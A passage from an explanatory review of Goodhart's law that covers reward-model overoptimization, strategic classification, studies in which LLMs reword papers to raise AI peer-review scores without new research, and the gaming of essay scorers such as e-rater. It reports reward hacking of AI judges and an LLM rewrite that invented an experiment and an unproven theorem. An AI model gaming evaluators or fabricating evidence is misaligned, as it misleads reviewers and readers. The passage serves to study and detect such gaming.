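where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from typical ones. Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from about 1.4 at n = 20 to 2.4 at n = 1,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer.

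Gao and colleagues also related the curve to the four Goodhart effects. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the share of a gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

The worked example follows this rule, with the quirk counted as part of the noise. The share is never negative, so under this rule true quality cannot fall as the proxy score rises. Since it did fall, some other effect had to be present, and the researchers thought it was mainly the extremal effect. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The results also come from one AI model standing in for humans, so they do not include the errors that human judges make.

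Later work has replaced some of these findings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and tested how much it helps to train the proxy on more data. The best gold score an optimizer could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth is very slow under either one. If the same holds for review scores, collecting many more past reviews will make an evaluator only a little safer to optimize against.

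The fall also occurs when the standard of truth is not an AI model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems, where success means a correct answer.

Optimizing against a proxy does not always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how common very large errors are in the proxy, with harm more likely when they are relatively common. In pre-screening, one odd phrase that raises the score by four points would do more damage than a thousand phrases worth a tenth of a point each, because a long enough search will eventually find it.

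Even a proxy with large errors can be safe to optimize against if good work scores higher than the bad work it overrates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n sampling can keep improving as n grows if correct answers dominate among the very highest scores. In a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that taking more samples steadily reduces error when the judge's standard is close enough to the truth. These results are a reason not to assume that every heavily revised paper has passed the point where further optimization makes it worse, but they do not show where that point is for any existing simulated evaluator.

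An accurate evaluator can also have an incomplete standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy written marking criteria. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's when they compared overall quality without them. The training had improved the qualities the criteria covered at the expense of others, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. A student who revises an essay against a rubric could have the same problem even if the simulated evaluator applies the rubric perfectly.

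### Why people choose tailoring

The model so far treats revisions as random draws, but authors decide how to spend their time. Economists and computer scientists study this choice as strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour because they know how someone will assess them. Much of the early work treated every such change as cheating.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can steer effort towards improvement. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only features that the activities affect, such as test scores, and turns those features into a final score. The person chooses the mix of activities that gives the highest score.

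Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to a student's result on each, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 units in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. (This assumes that each extra unit is worth the same; with diminishing returns, the teacher may need different weights.) The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by weighting the two suitably, even though it is never the quickest way to raise either mark alone.

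Whether such a balance exists depends on how much time a student needs to replace studying with cheating and copying. Replacing one hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of each, or 1.33 hours in total. Because this is more than one hour, suitable weights exist. If the total were below one hour, the student could get the same marks without studying and use the remaining time to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in that case, no scoring rule that never penalises a student for doing better on every feature can make studying worthwhile. They also prove that if any rule of this kind can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can.

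Suppose a day of new experiments, like studying in the earlier example, adds 2 units each to a paper's scores for soundness and contribution, while a day of rewording, like cheating, adds 3 units to one score or the other. As before, replacing a day of experiments takes 1.33 days of rewording, so a conference can find weights that favour experiments. If an AI assistant makes rewording ten times as fast, the same replacement takes 0.13 days, or about an hour of an eight-hour day, and no choice of weights can favour experiments.

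The effect depends on how much the assistant speeds up tailoring relative to experiments. If it also made experiments ten times as fast, the total would return to 1.33 days and the conference could again reward experiments. Assistants do speed up some real work, such as coding and statistical checks, but they can't do much to shorten the time it takes to recruit patients or grow cells. They therefore probably favour tailoring most in fields where the real work is physical.

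The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that rewording can keep raising a score indefinitely, since in practice the gains must run out at some point. An author who wants the highest possible score would then use up the easy gains in an afternoon and spend the remaining weeks on experiments. An author who only wants the paper accepted may not, because once rewording lifts it above the threshold, there is no further reason to run them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who want to pass a threshold with reasonable probability, which is closer to the situation of someone submitting to a conference.

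The same extension covers people who do not fully know the evaluator's rule. Their uncertainty limits tailoring, because an author who can't tell which wording earns points has less reason to work on it. A simulated evaluator reduces that uncertainty by letting the author test each change. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubted that evaluators could protect themselves by keeping their rules secret, since evaluators' decisions leak information that gives insiders an advantage. Pre-screening lets outsiders learn about the rule as well, which is fairer but makes tailoring easier.

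### Rewarding improvement requires knowing its causes

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows which activities count as improvement and how each one affects the features. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that this is a strong assumption. They define improvement as responding to a scoring rule in a way that raises the quality the rule is meant to predict, and they call tailoring "gaming".

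Their example is a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Contributing might make people better programmers, or better programmers might contribute more. The records of past applicants could look the same in both cases, but a rule that rewards contributions produces better programmers only in the first case and just more contributions in the second.

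Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design rules that reward improvement without working out cause and effect. The proof imagines a method that, for any set of variables, either finds a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose two variables, such as contributions and skill, are directly related, and the goal is to improve skill when people can change only their contributions. The method will find a rule that works only if contributions affect skill. Repeating this test for each pair of directly related variables would reveal the direction of every cause, so having such a method means having causal knowledge that data on past cases generally can't provide alone.

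The same limit applies to simulated evaluators fitted to past decisions. Papers with a long section on limitations may have scored higher in past reviews, but this does not establish whether asking authors for such a section makes the research better. To find out, someone would have to ask some authors to add one, leave others alone, and compare the results.

An evaluator can sometimes encourage better work by rewarding a symptom of quality rather than a cause. Miller and colleagues give a case where this works because people find it easier to change the symptom together with its cause than to change the symptom alone. A table showing how much results vary between runs is a symptom of careful work. The table does not make the experiment careful, but an honest author can produce it only by repeating the experiment. An assistant that invented plausible numbers would break this link by making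 the table easy to produce without the repeated runs.

Miller and colleagues say that their proof does not rule out good incentives. Researchers can learn about causes through experiments, but a larger archive of old reviews cannot replace those experiments.

### Feedback that finds real faults

Simulated reviews often point out genuine mistakes, such as a missing control, and fixing them improves the paper. The model allows for this in two ways. First, revisions may differ more in quality than in the worked example. With one review per draft and a spread in quality of 1 point instead of 0.2, two thirds of the gain would come from better quality. Second, a useful comment can raise the quality of every later draft, which random rewording would not do.

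In the model, the shares depend on how much the revisions vary in quality and on the size of the evaluator's quirks and noise, so pre-screening need not be mostly tailoring. The spreads in the worked example suit a rewritten abstract better than a new set of experiments. The shares have to be measured for each tool and type of revision.

A fresh review from the same simulated evaluator removes the effect of luck from the score. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. A held-out evaluator also removes the effect of quirks unique to the simulated evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this idea to detect tailoring during training by scoring the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from a different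 model family. One judge may be stricter than the other, so the warning sign is a gap between their scores that widens during training.

Shared quirks are harder to remove. In the last row of the table, where the held-out evaluator's quirks have a correlation of 0.5 with the simulated evaluator's, the held-out score would rise by 0.54 points. Only 0.13 of that is improvement, so even this check would overstate the improvement by a factor of about four. To separate the improvement from the effect of shared quirks, an experimenter needs expert judges who do not share them, or a revision that changes only the presentation.

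## Experiments that raise AI peer-review scores without changing the research

Five studies from 2026 had LLMs revise papers without doing any new research, though some kept the content fixed more strictly than others. In all five, some of the revisions raised AI reviewers' scores. The gains ranged from more than a point on a 10-point scale to barely more than noise.

### One automatic rewrite

Baumann and colleagues tested the simplest version, a single 25-cent rewrite in response to an AI review, on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They tried all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Across all combinations, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on the 10-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Because the average includes every rewrite, lucky and unlucky reviews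 should roughly cancel out.

The experiment's weakness is that it did not keep the papers' content fixed. The rewriting model had instructions to resolve every criticism and add whatever the reviewer had found missing, although it could not run experiments. Baumann and colleagues inspected five of the papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper now included an invented experiment with accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no proof. Baumann and colleagues also report added interpretations of results that the real experiments did not support.

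A careful reviewer who noticed any of this would lower the score. The 0.45 points therefore reflect tone, fabrication and possibly some real clarification, in unknown proportions.

### Searching for a better abstract

Li and colleagues kept tighter control by changing only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. They used 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from Agents4Science, a conference for research papers written by AI. They reworded abstracts in three ways: by keeping the meaning, by writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and by exaggerating the paper's contribution. For each method, a program searched about 20 versions and chose among them by their average score from six AI reviews. They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the final version.

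A paper counted as a success if its average score rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. With the best of the three kinds of rewording, about 38% of papers succeeded. The reported average gains, 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, include only these successes. If the other papers' scores did not change, the average gains over all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.33 points.

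Taking the best of three also makes a chance success more likely. A paper whose abstract made no difference could have up to a 15% probability of passing at least one of the three tests. That is well below 38%, so the effect is real, but a few of the successes may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers had a higher average score after at least one kind of rewording, but they did not require the increase to be statistically significant. This figure is much weaker evidence because scores can also rise by chance. If someone scores an unchanged paper four times and there are no ties, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the last three scores will be higher than the first.

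The researchers tried only the new-abstract method on 20 published articles from the journal *Nature Communications*, and the results were weaker. With Gemini 3 Flash, four articles (20%) gained significantly, by an average of 0.66 points. With GPT-5.4 Mini, only one (5%) did, which is about as many as would be expected by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the abstract matters less in journal articles because they are about twice as long as conference papers. Published articles may also start with higher scores, which would leave less room for a gain.

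The researchers warn that inflated AI reviews could lead editors to accept papers they would otherwise have rejected, but this is untested because the experiments did not include human or simulated editors. The AAAI survey doesn't provide evidence on this either, because the AI reviews there contained no scores to inflate.

### Repeated revision with the evidence fixed

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised whole papers without changing the evidence. They collected more than 500 recent machine-learning papers that no conference or journal had yet published, which made it less likely that the AI reviewers had been trained on them. The revision program could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. It could reword descriptions of the methods and results, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers.

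The program ran for up to eight rounds. In each round, it identified complaints that recurred across three AI reviews, chose types of edits to address them, revised the paper and got three new reviews. A separate AI judge compared the new reviews with the original ones. The program kept a version only if praise had increased without criticism getting much worse, and a combined measure of score and comments beat the best version so far.

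The average score rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Among the three reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4's average score rose the most, from 3.80 to 5.27, and GPT-5-mini's rose the least, from 5.12 to 6.03.

Luck explains little of the gain. When Claude Sonnet 4, the noisiest of the three, reviewed the same version three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Even if the program had picked the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions and reused those reviews for the final score, luck would have added only about 0.23 points on average.

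It is less certain that the content stayed the same. Three people compared 30 of the revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which, and by their ratings only 20 of the pairs were equivalent in scientific content. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), the experimental set-up averaged 1.93 and the methods 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97. Even the results, whose numbers the program could not change, averaged 1.60.

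Yang and colleagues regard these ratings as consistent with unchanged science, because the lowest ones concern how the paper frames its findings. But reviewers are supposed to assess a paper's claims as well as its experiments. The ratings show that the claims changed, but they don't distinguish revisions that claim more on the same evidence, which make a paper worse, from revisions that drop an unsupported claim, which make it better.

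When the criticisms concerned missing experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, the gains from rewording levelled off at scores of about 5.0 to 5.5. These papers would still have fallen short, since a 6 on the ICLR scale is just above the acceptance threshold. The AI reviewers apparently penalized missing evidence, though too lightly.

### Scores that change without any edits

Hatzel and colleagues checked how often scores rise without editing, because an author whose score rises after ten rounds of editing will probably credit the edits. They had Qwen-3.6-35B, an open-weight model, review their 984 ACL papers and had an LLM make one edit to each paper in response, repeating this cycle ten times. The instructions allowed only cosmetic changes, and the program kept each edit whether or not the score improved.

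At the end, 36% of papers scored higher than at the start and 22% scored lower. When the researchers had the model review the unedited papers ten times, 27% scored higher at the end and 28% scored lower.

Editing therefore added about 9 percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and cut the share whose scores fell by about 6. The average shift was a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally considered a small effect. Without the comparison, the 36% figure would have looked like a much stronger result. Noise affects the average gain less than the share of papers that gained, because lucky and unlucky scores offset each other in an average.

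Hatzel and colleagues also tried looser instructions modelled on those of Baumann and colleagues, without the parts that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. Scores rose for 31% of papers and fell for 25%, a difference they did not count as significant. In a third version, they allowed the editing model to invent evidence. Scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 28%, so fabrication worked no better than cosmetic editing. The model mostly added descriptions of methods and experiments. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training discouraged bolder inventions.

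The experiment used only one reviewing model, which was the least consistent of the three open-weight models checked. Other reviewers may be more consistent. The permitted edits also included reorganising a paper without changing its meaning, which could improve the paper.

### Which kinds of wording matter

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately tested several kinds of wording that the other experiments had mixed together. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human score. Two LLMs rewrote each paper in opposite directions along six dimensions, for example presenting its novelty assertively in one version and cautiously in the other. With the originals and some more elaborate rewrites, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five AI reviewers wrote about 42,000 reviews of them, and the experiment cost about $29,000 in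 model fees.

Comparing opposite versions is a good way to control for any general effect of an LLM's rewriting, such as a smoother style. Both versions should have that effect, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score, in points on the 10-point scale.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
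|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Scores differed most with how strongly a paper presented its evidence, novelty and scope. Simple and complex language scored almost the same. Cautious claims about novelty lowered scores by nearly twice as much as assertive ones raised them, so an author who is careful not to overstate a result may lose points for it. Li, Wang and colleagues also told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. These stricter instructions lowered scores by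 an average of 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effects of wording.

The main weakness is again in how the experiment controlled for content. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the science, but the automatic checks covered structural elements such as citations, labels and equations, so they can't detect a claim that the rewriting made stronger than its evidence supports.

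Yang and colleagues also found that reframing worked better than polishing. The program produced a new best version in 49% of rounds in which it repositioned the paper against earlier work and 45% of rounds in which it expanded the discussion of the results, compared with 28% of rounds that included sentence-level polishing and 31% of all rounds. Because the program chose the edits itself and often combined several, these rates do not isolate the effect of each kind of edit. The opposite versions in Li and Wang's experiment are better evidence of those separate effects.

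Highlighting a paper's strengths worked more reliably than answering criticisms. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge found stronger praise after 86% of rounds but milder criticism after only 68%. In the other 32%, the criticism became harsher. Even among rounds that raised the overall score, about one in six brought harsher criticism of the paper's weaknesses.

In one of their examples, a paper tested on two datasets went from a score of 3 to a score of 6 after revision. The first review said that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The revised paper described the same two as complementary, and the new review repeated that description as a strength and made the complaint more mildly. The first review also criticised the paper for not analysing computing costs. That criticism disappeared, deservedly, after the program added such an analysis to the discussion.

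### Whether the gains transfer to other AI reviewers

An author rarely knows which model a reviewer will use, so a score gain is more useful if it carries over to other models. Yang and colleagues had each of their three AI reviewers score papers that the program had revised for the other two. Scores rose by an average of 1.42 points with the reviewer a paper was revised for and 0.88 points with a different one, so about 60% of the gain carried over.

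The gains varied widely around the average. Papers revised to score higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.20 points from that model but 1.93 from Claude Sonnet 4. Papers revised for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Changing the review guidelines mattered less. Papers revised under ICLR's guidelines gained 1.20 points when reviewed under the same guidelines, where scores run from 1 to 10. They gained 0.60 points under NeurIPS's guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's, where scores both run from 1 to 6. Those gains are 13%, 12% and 11% of the available range.

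Rewritten abstracts also raised scores with a different model or different review instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that success rates generally fell in these cases, while the average gain among successes stayed about the same. The similar average is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because small gains would usually have failed the significance test and been excluded from it.

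Similarities between AI reviews may help explain why gains transfer. Baumann and colleagues converted reviews into lists of numbers that represent their wording and meaning, then measured how close the lists were. AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7% more similar to each other than human reviews were. Across different papers, GPT-5.1's reviews were 37% more similar to one another than human reviews were, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 18% more similar. Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers used the same words to question how a method would handle something. An author can prepare for a stock question more easily than for one that only a specialist would think of.

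Some of this similarity comes from the experiment, in which every AI reviewer had the same instructions and format. Among real ICLR 2026 reviews, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers were only about 4% more similar than the remaining reviews were, and the difference fell to about 2% among reviews of comparable length. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar judgement, since two reviewers can use the same phrases and still disagree about a paper.

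One rewrite also raised the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers by 6.5%. Baumann and colleagues fear that scientific writing will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. That could happen, but the experiment doesn't show that the reviewers' preferences caused the increase, because an LLM that rewrites 60 papers will probably make them sound more alike whoever reviews them.

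### Why the gains differ so much

Part of the answer is how hard the program searched. Yang and colleagues compared four methods on a smaller set of papers, with these average gains:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Eight rounds, abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Eight rounds, whole paper, fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
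| Up to eight rounds, whole paper, edits chosen in response to reviews | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The first two methods are Yang and colleagues' own versions of earlier experiments and may not represent them fairly. But with the same reviewers, the most thorough search raised scores about four times as much as a single rewrite. Li and Zhang's group also tried a search with about 17 times the usual budget on a paper whose earlier gain of half a point was not significant. The larger search added roughly another point. This was only one paper, but the result suggests that some of the failures in the main experiment would have succeeded with a larger budget.

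Making the rewriting more elaborate, as distinct from adding more search, raised scores only slightly. Li and Wang's group combined all six kinds of strengthening in one rewrite and gained an average of 0.20 points, compared with 0.16 for a single kind. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the combined version gained 0.03. Giving the rewriter a review between two passes did not reliably beat two passes without one, and further passes added less and less.

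Differences in procedure may explain why Yang and colleagues' repeated revision produced larger gains than these experiments. Their program tested each version on the target AI reviewer and discarded the failures. Li and Wang used the rewriting model's own review to guide the second pass and counted the result whether or not it was better. Hatzel and colleagues also kept every edit, and they too found a small effect. Choosing versions by the target reviewer's score may therefore matter more than sophisticated instructions, although no experiment has varied only how versions are selected.

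The reviewing model also matters. In Li and Wang's data, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its scores even for the stronger versions when GPT-5.5 had written them. But differences between reviewers don't fully explain why score gains varied across studies. The same reviewer, GPT-5-mini, raised its scores by an average of 0.91 points for papers from Yang and colleagues' search, but by only 0.17 to 0.33, depending on the rewriter, for papers that Li and Wang's group had strengthened in one respect. The two studies also used different papers and review instructions, so search probably explains only part of that gap. None of the five studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and newer reviewers could be easier or harder to sway.

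The starting score is harder to interpret. In Li and Wang's experiment, low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall, often whether the wording was made stronger or weaker. For example, among GPT-5.5's rewrites, papers that GPT-5-mini had first scored 4 or 5 gained 0.67 points with stronger wording and 0.49 with weaker wording. Papers first scored 8 or higher lost 0.76 points with stronger wording and 1.24 with weaker wording.

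If opposite edits both raise a score, their wording is probably not the main reason. Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation. A paper with an unusually low first score was probably unlucky, and on average it will score higher next time even if nobody edits it. The human scores support this explanation, since the AI scores of papers that human reviewers had rated poorly were not consistently easier to change. Subtracting the weaker version's score from the stronger one's removes the luck of the first review and leaves a wording effect of 0.18 points for the low-scoring papers and 0.47 for the high-scoring ones, so in this example the low-scoring papers were less sensitive to wording.

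Li and Zhang's group found that rewording the abstract succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had at first clearly rejected, but for fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Regression to the mean could explain some of that difference, though averaging eight reviews reduces the effect of chance. Hatzel and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping papers by ACL's decisions instead of AI scores. Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 42% of rejected papers and lowered those of 19%, compared with 33% and 24% for accepted papers. Weaker papers may therefore have more to gain, but grouping papers by AI score probably exaggerates the difference.

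### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

Reviewers are supposed to reward clear writing, so authors may deserve some of these gains. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but they reply that their rewriting was fully automatic and aimed at the reviewer's preferences, and that it would make papers more alike even if it made them clearer. The first point is about the purpose of the edits, but an author who only wants a higher score can still make a paper clearer. Whether authors deserve the gains depends on whether the scores rose because of clarity.

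ICLR reviewers rate a paper's presentation, its soundness (whether the methods are valid and the evidence supports the claims) and its contribution. Li and Zhang's group found that with a new abstract, the soundness and contribution ratings rose more than the presentation rating, although the experiments were unchanged. This suggests that clarity was not the main reason for the higher scores, since presentation should have risen most if the new abstract had only made the paper easier to read.

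This finding may be biased, because the researchers reported these ratings only for papers whose overall score had risen significantly. If soundness affects the overall score more than presentation does, selecting those papers would favour cases in which the soundness rating rose. Li and Wang did not select papers by whether their scores rose, and they also found that emphasis on evidence and assertiveness about novelty had larger effects on contribution and soundness than on presentation.

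A rise in the soundness rating can still be legitimate. Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence makes a paper sounder without any new experiment, and a better explanation can help a reviewer find evidence that was already there. But AI reviewers gave lower scores to narrower claims in Li and Wang's experiment, and often gave higher scores to exaggerated abstracts in Li and Zhang's. A reviewer who checked claims against evidence would have changed the scores in the opposite direction.

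Li and Zhang's group also found that the abstracts did not become more fluent, but that evidence is weaker. They used an old language model to measure how predictable each text was, and predictable prose isn't necessarily clear. Li and Wang's experiment gives a better reason to doubt that readability drives the scores, because making the language simpler or more complex had almost no effect. Clarity may account for part of the gains, but these experiments can't show how much.

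### The missing human reviews

None of the five studies had experts review the original and revised papers without knowing which was which. The people who checked Yang and colleagues' revisions judged whether the content was the same, not which version was better. Baumann and colleagues inspected a few papers themselves, knowing that an LLM had rewritten them. Li and Zhang's formal definition of tailoring requires that expert human reviewers' judgement stay nearly constant, but they did not test this with any experts. They assumed it because only the abstract had changed.

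Hatzel and colleagues call human review of the edited papers the best test, but say it is virtually impossible to run once the edits have been made. A reviewer who has read one version can't judge the other without being influenced by the first. Different reviewers could each read one version, chosen at random, but disagreement among human reviewers makes gains hard to detect. If individual scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment with one human review of each version would need about 24 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.21 points, and about 140 to have the same chance of detecting a gain of half a point.

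Such an experiment would show whether tailoring a paper to an AI reviewer also raises its scores from human reviewers. It would not fully show whether the paper had improved, because bold claims might impress people too. The reviewers would also have to check each version's claims against its evidence, which takes longer than giving a score.

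## What writers do and learn when a program scores their essays

The peer-review experiments lacked expert human marks for the manipulated papers, but researchers on automated essay scoring had collected expert marks for manipulated essays by 2001. Their field also raises the question of whether practising against a program makes students better writers. This matters less in peer review, where the goal is a good paper, than in teaching, where students need to learn to write the next essay alone.

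### How early scoring programs worked

The American researcher Ellis Page developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) recounts that Page knew a computer could not judge whether a word was apt. As a proxy, he had it count the words in an essay that were not on a list of common words, because students with better diction probably use rarer words.

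According to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006), the American testing company Educational Testing Service (ETS) has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999. The program measures features such as the rate of grammatical errors, the rarity of the vocabulary and average word length. It estimates organisation and development by counting an essay's parts, which are roughly its paragraphs, and measuring their length. A regression then weights the features to match human marks, as in PaperReview.ai's scoring formula.

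This works well on ordinary essays. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's studies of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. On essays that argue for an opinion, e-rater's scores correlated at 0.79 with a human marker's, while two human markers' scores correlated at 0.74. Adding measures of topic-specific vocabulary raised e-rater's correlation only to 0.80. The ETS researchers inferred that human markers gave content little weight. Another explanation is that students who write fluently also tend to have more to say. Form would then predict the mark even when the marker cares about content, as long as students don't work on form alone.

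### Essays written to mislead e-rater

*Stumping e-rater* (2001), which Wendler and Bridgeman's collection summarises, reports ETS's test of its own scoring program. Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to trick e-rater and told them how it worked, including which cue words it searched for. Twenty-seven people, from undergraduates to linguistics professors, wrote 63 essays on four GRE questions. The researchers asked each writer for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and some that would score lower. Two trained markers who did not know the writers' intentions scored every essay on the same six-point scale as the program.

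Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, eight of them by two points or more. The most inflated scores went to essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. Other essays that scored too high rambled or used faulty logic, but had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The writers were much less successful at getting scores that were too low. Only 10 of 24 attempts worked, about what guessing would achieve.

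The 26 successes slightly overstate the writers' skill. At the time, e-rater gave few very high or very low scores, so it would have overrated many bad essays even if the writers hadn't tried to trick it. That could explain gaps of half a point or a point, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps of three points or more on three of the essays.

Around the same time, many of the same researchers tested e-rater on honest essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. The program scored within a point of the human markers 93% of the time. It did so only about 65% of the time on the essays written to mislead it, though the two human markers were still within a point of each other on 92% of those essays. The program's accuracy on honest essays was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on essays meant to mislead it.

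In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. They built it over four weekly meetings. One of its essays begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Four scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

Perelman paid to submit BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, which used e-rater to score them. Of 38 essays, 16 received the top score of 6, and none received less than 4. Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, because Perelman had shuffled together the paragraphs of two shorter texts to exploit e-rater's tendency to give longer essays higher scores. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that one further essay received a 0 under a rule for off-topic or unreadable answers, with a warning about its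 length.

### The testing company's reply

In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) repeated the test on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays and scoring them with e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. A 2016 version marked many of them lower, though still far above what they deserved.

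The researchers then trained a detector on e-rater's own measurements, and it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without error. It could do this because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that its essays' word-rarity scores did not overlap with those of real students' essays. The scoring formula had rewarded rare words no matter how rare they were, which is an extremal Goodhart effect. On 434,656 essays from real tests, the detector flagged 90 by the paper's detailed count (the abstract gives 76, the figure for one of the five tasks). Human markers had judged 89 of the 90 unscorable or given them a 1.

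Perelman replied that the detector addressed a nonexistent problem, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can memorise long words and learn to pad their essays, and the detector would probably miss that. Cahill and colleagues partly agree, noting that an essay with a little nonsense among sensible text would be harder to catch. They also cite an earlier ETS experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

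ETS's stronger defence was its use of human markers. In the GRE procedure that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, a human marks each essay and e-rater only checks the result. If the two disagree, a second human marks the essay, and the final score comes from humans alone. The practice website was a simulated evaluator with large quirks, the worst of which the exam's human markers did not share. A student who practised by padding essays would have learned a habit that the exam did not reward in the same way.

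ETS chose this procedure partly because e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human markers did. The gap did not appear for Taiwan, where many people speak the same language. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes suggested that coaching schools on the mainland had students memorise long, well-written passages. A human marker might notice that such a passage only loosely fitted the question, while e-rater would score it highly for grammar and structure. This is plausibly a case of real candidates tailoring their essays, but the researchers offered it as one possible explanation and did not test it.

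### Language models as markers

An LLM can respond to what an essay says, so BABEL's nonsense essays are a poor test of an LLM scorer's weaknesses. Recent studies have looked for subtler weaknesses, starting with how an essay's length affects its score.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 16. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one. The best open-weight model reached 0.60, below the 0.70 that testing programmes usually require and the 0.745 that earlier research found between human markers. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, but on only 50 essays, so its true agreement could be from about 0.59 to 0.85.

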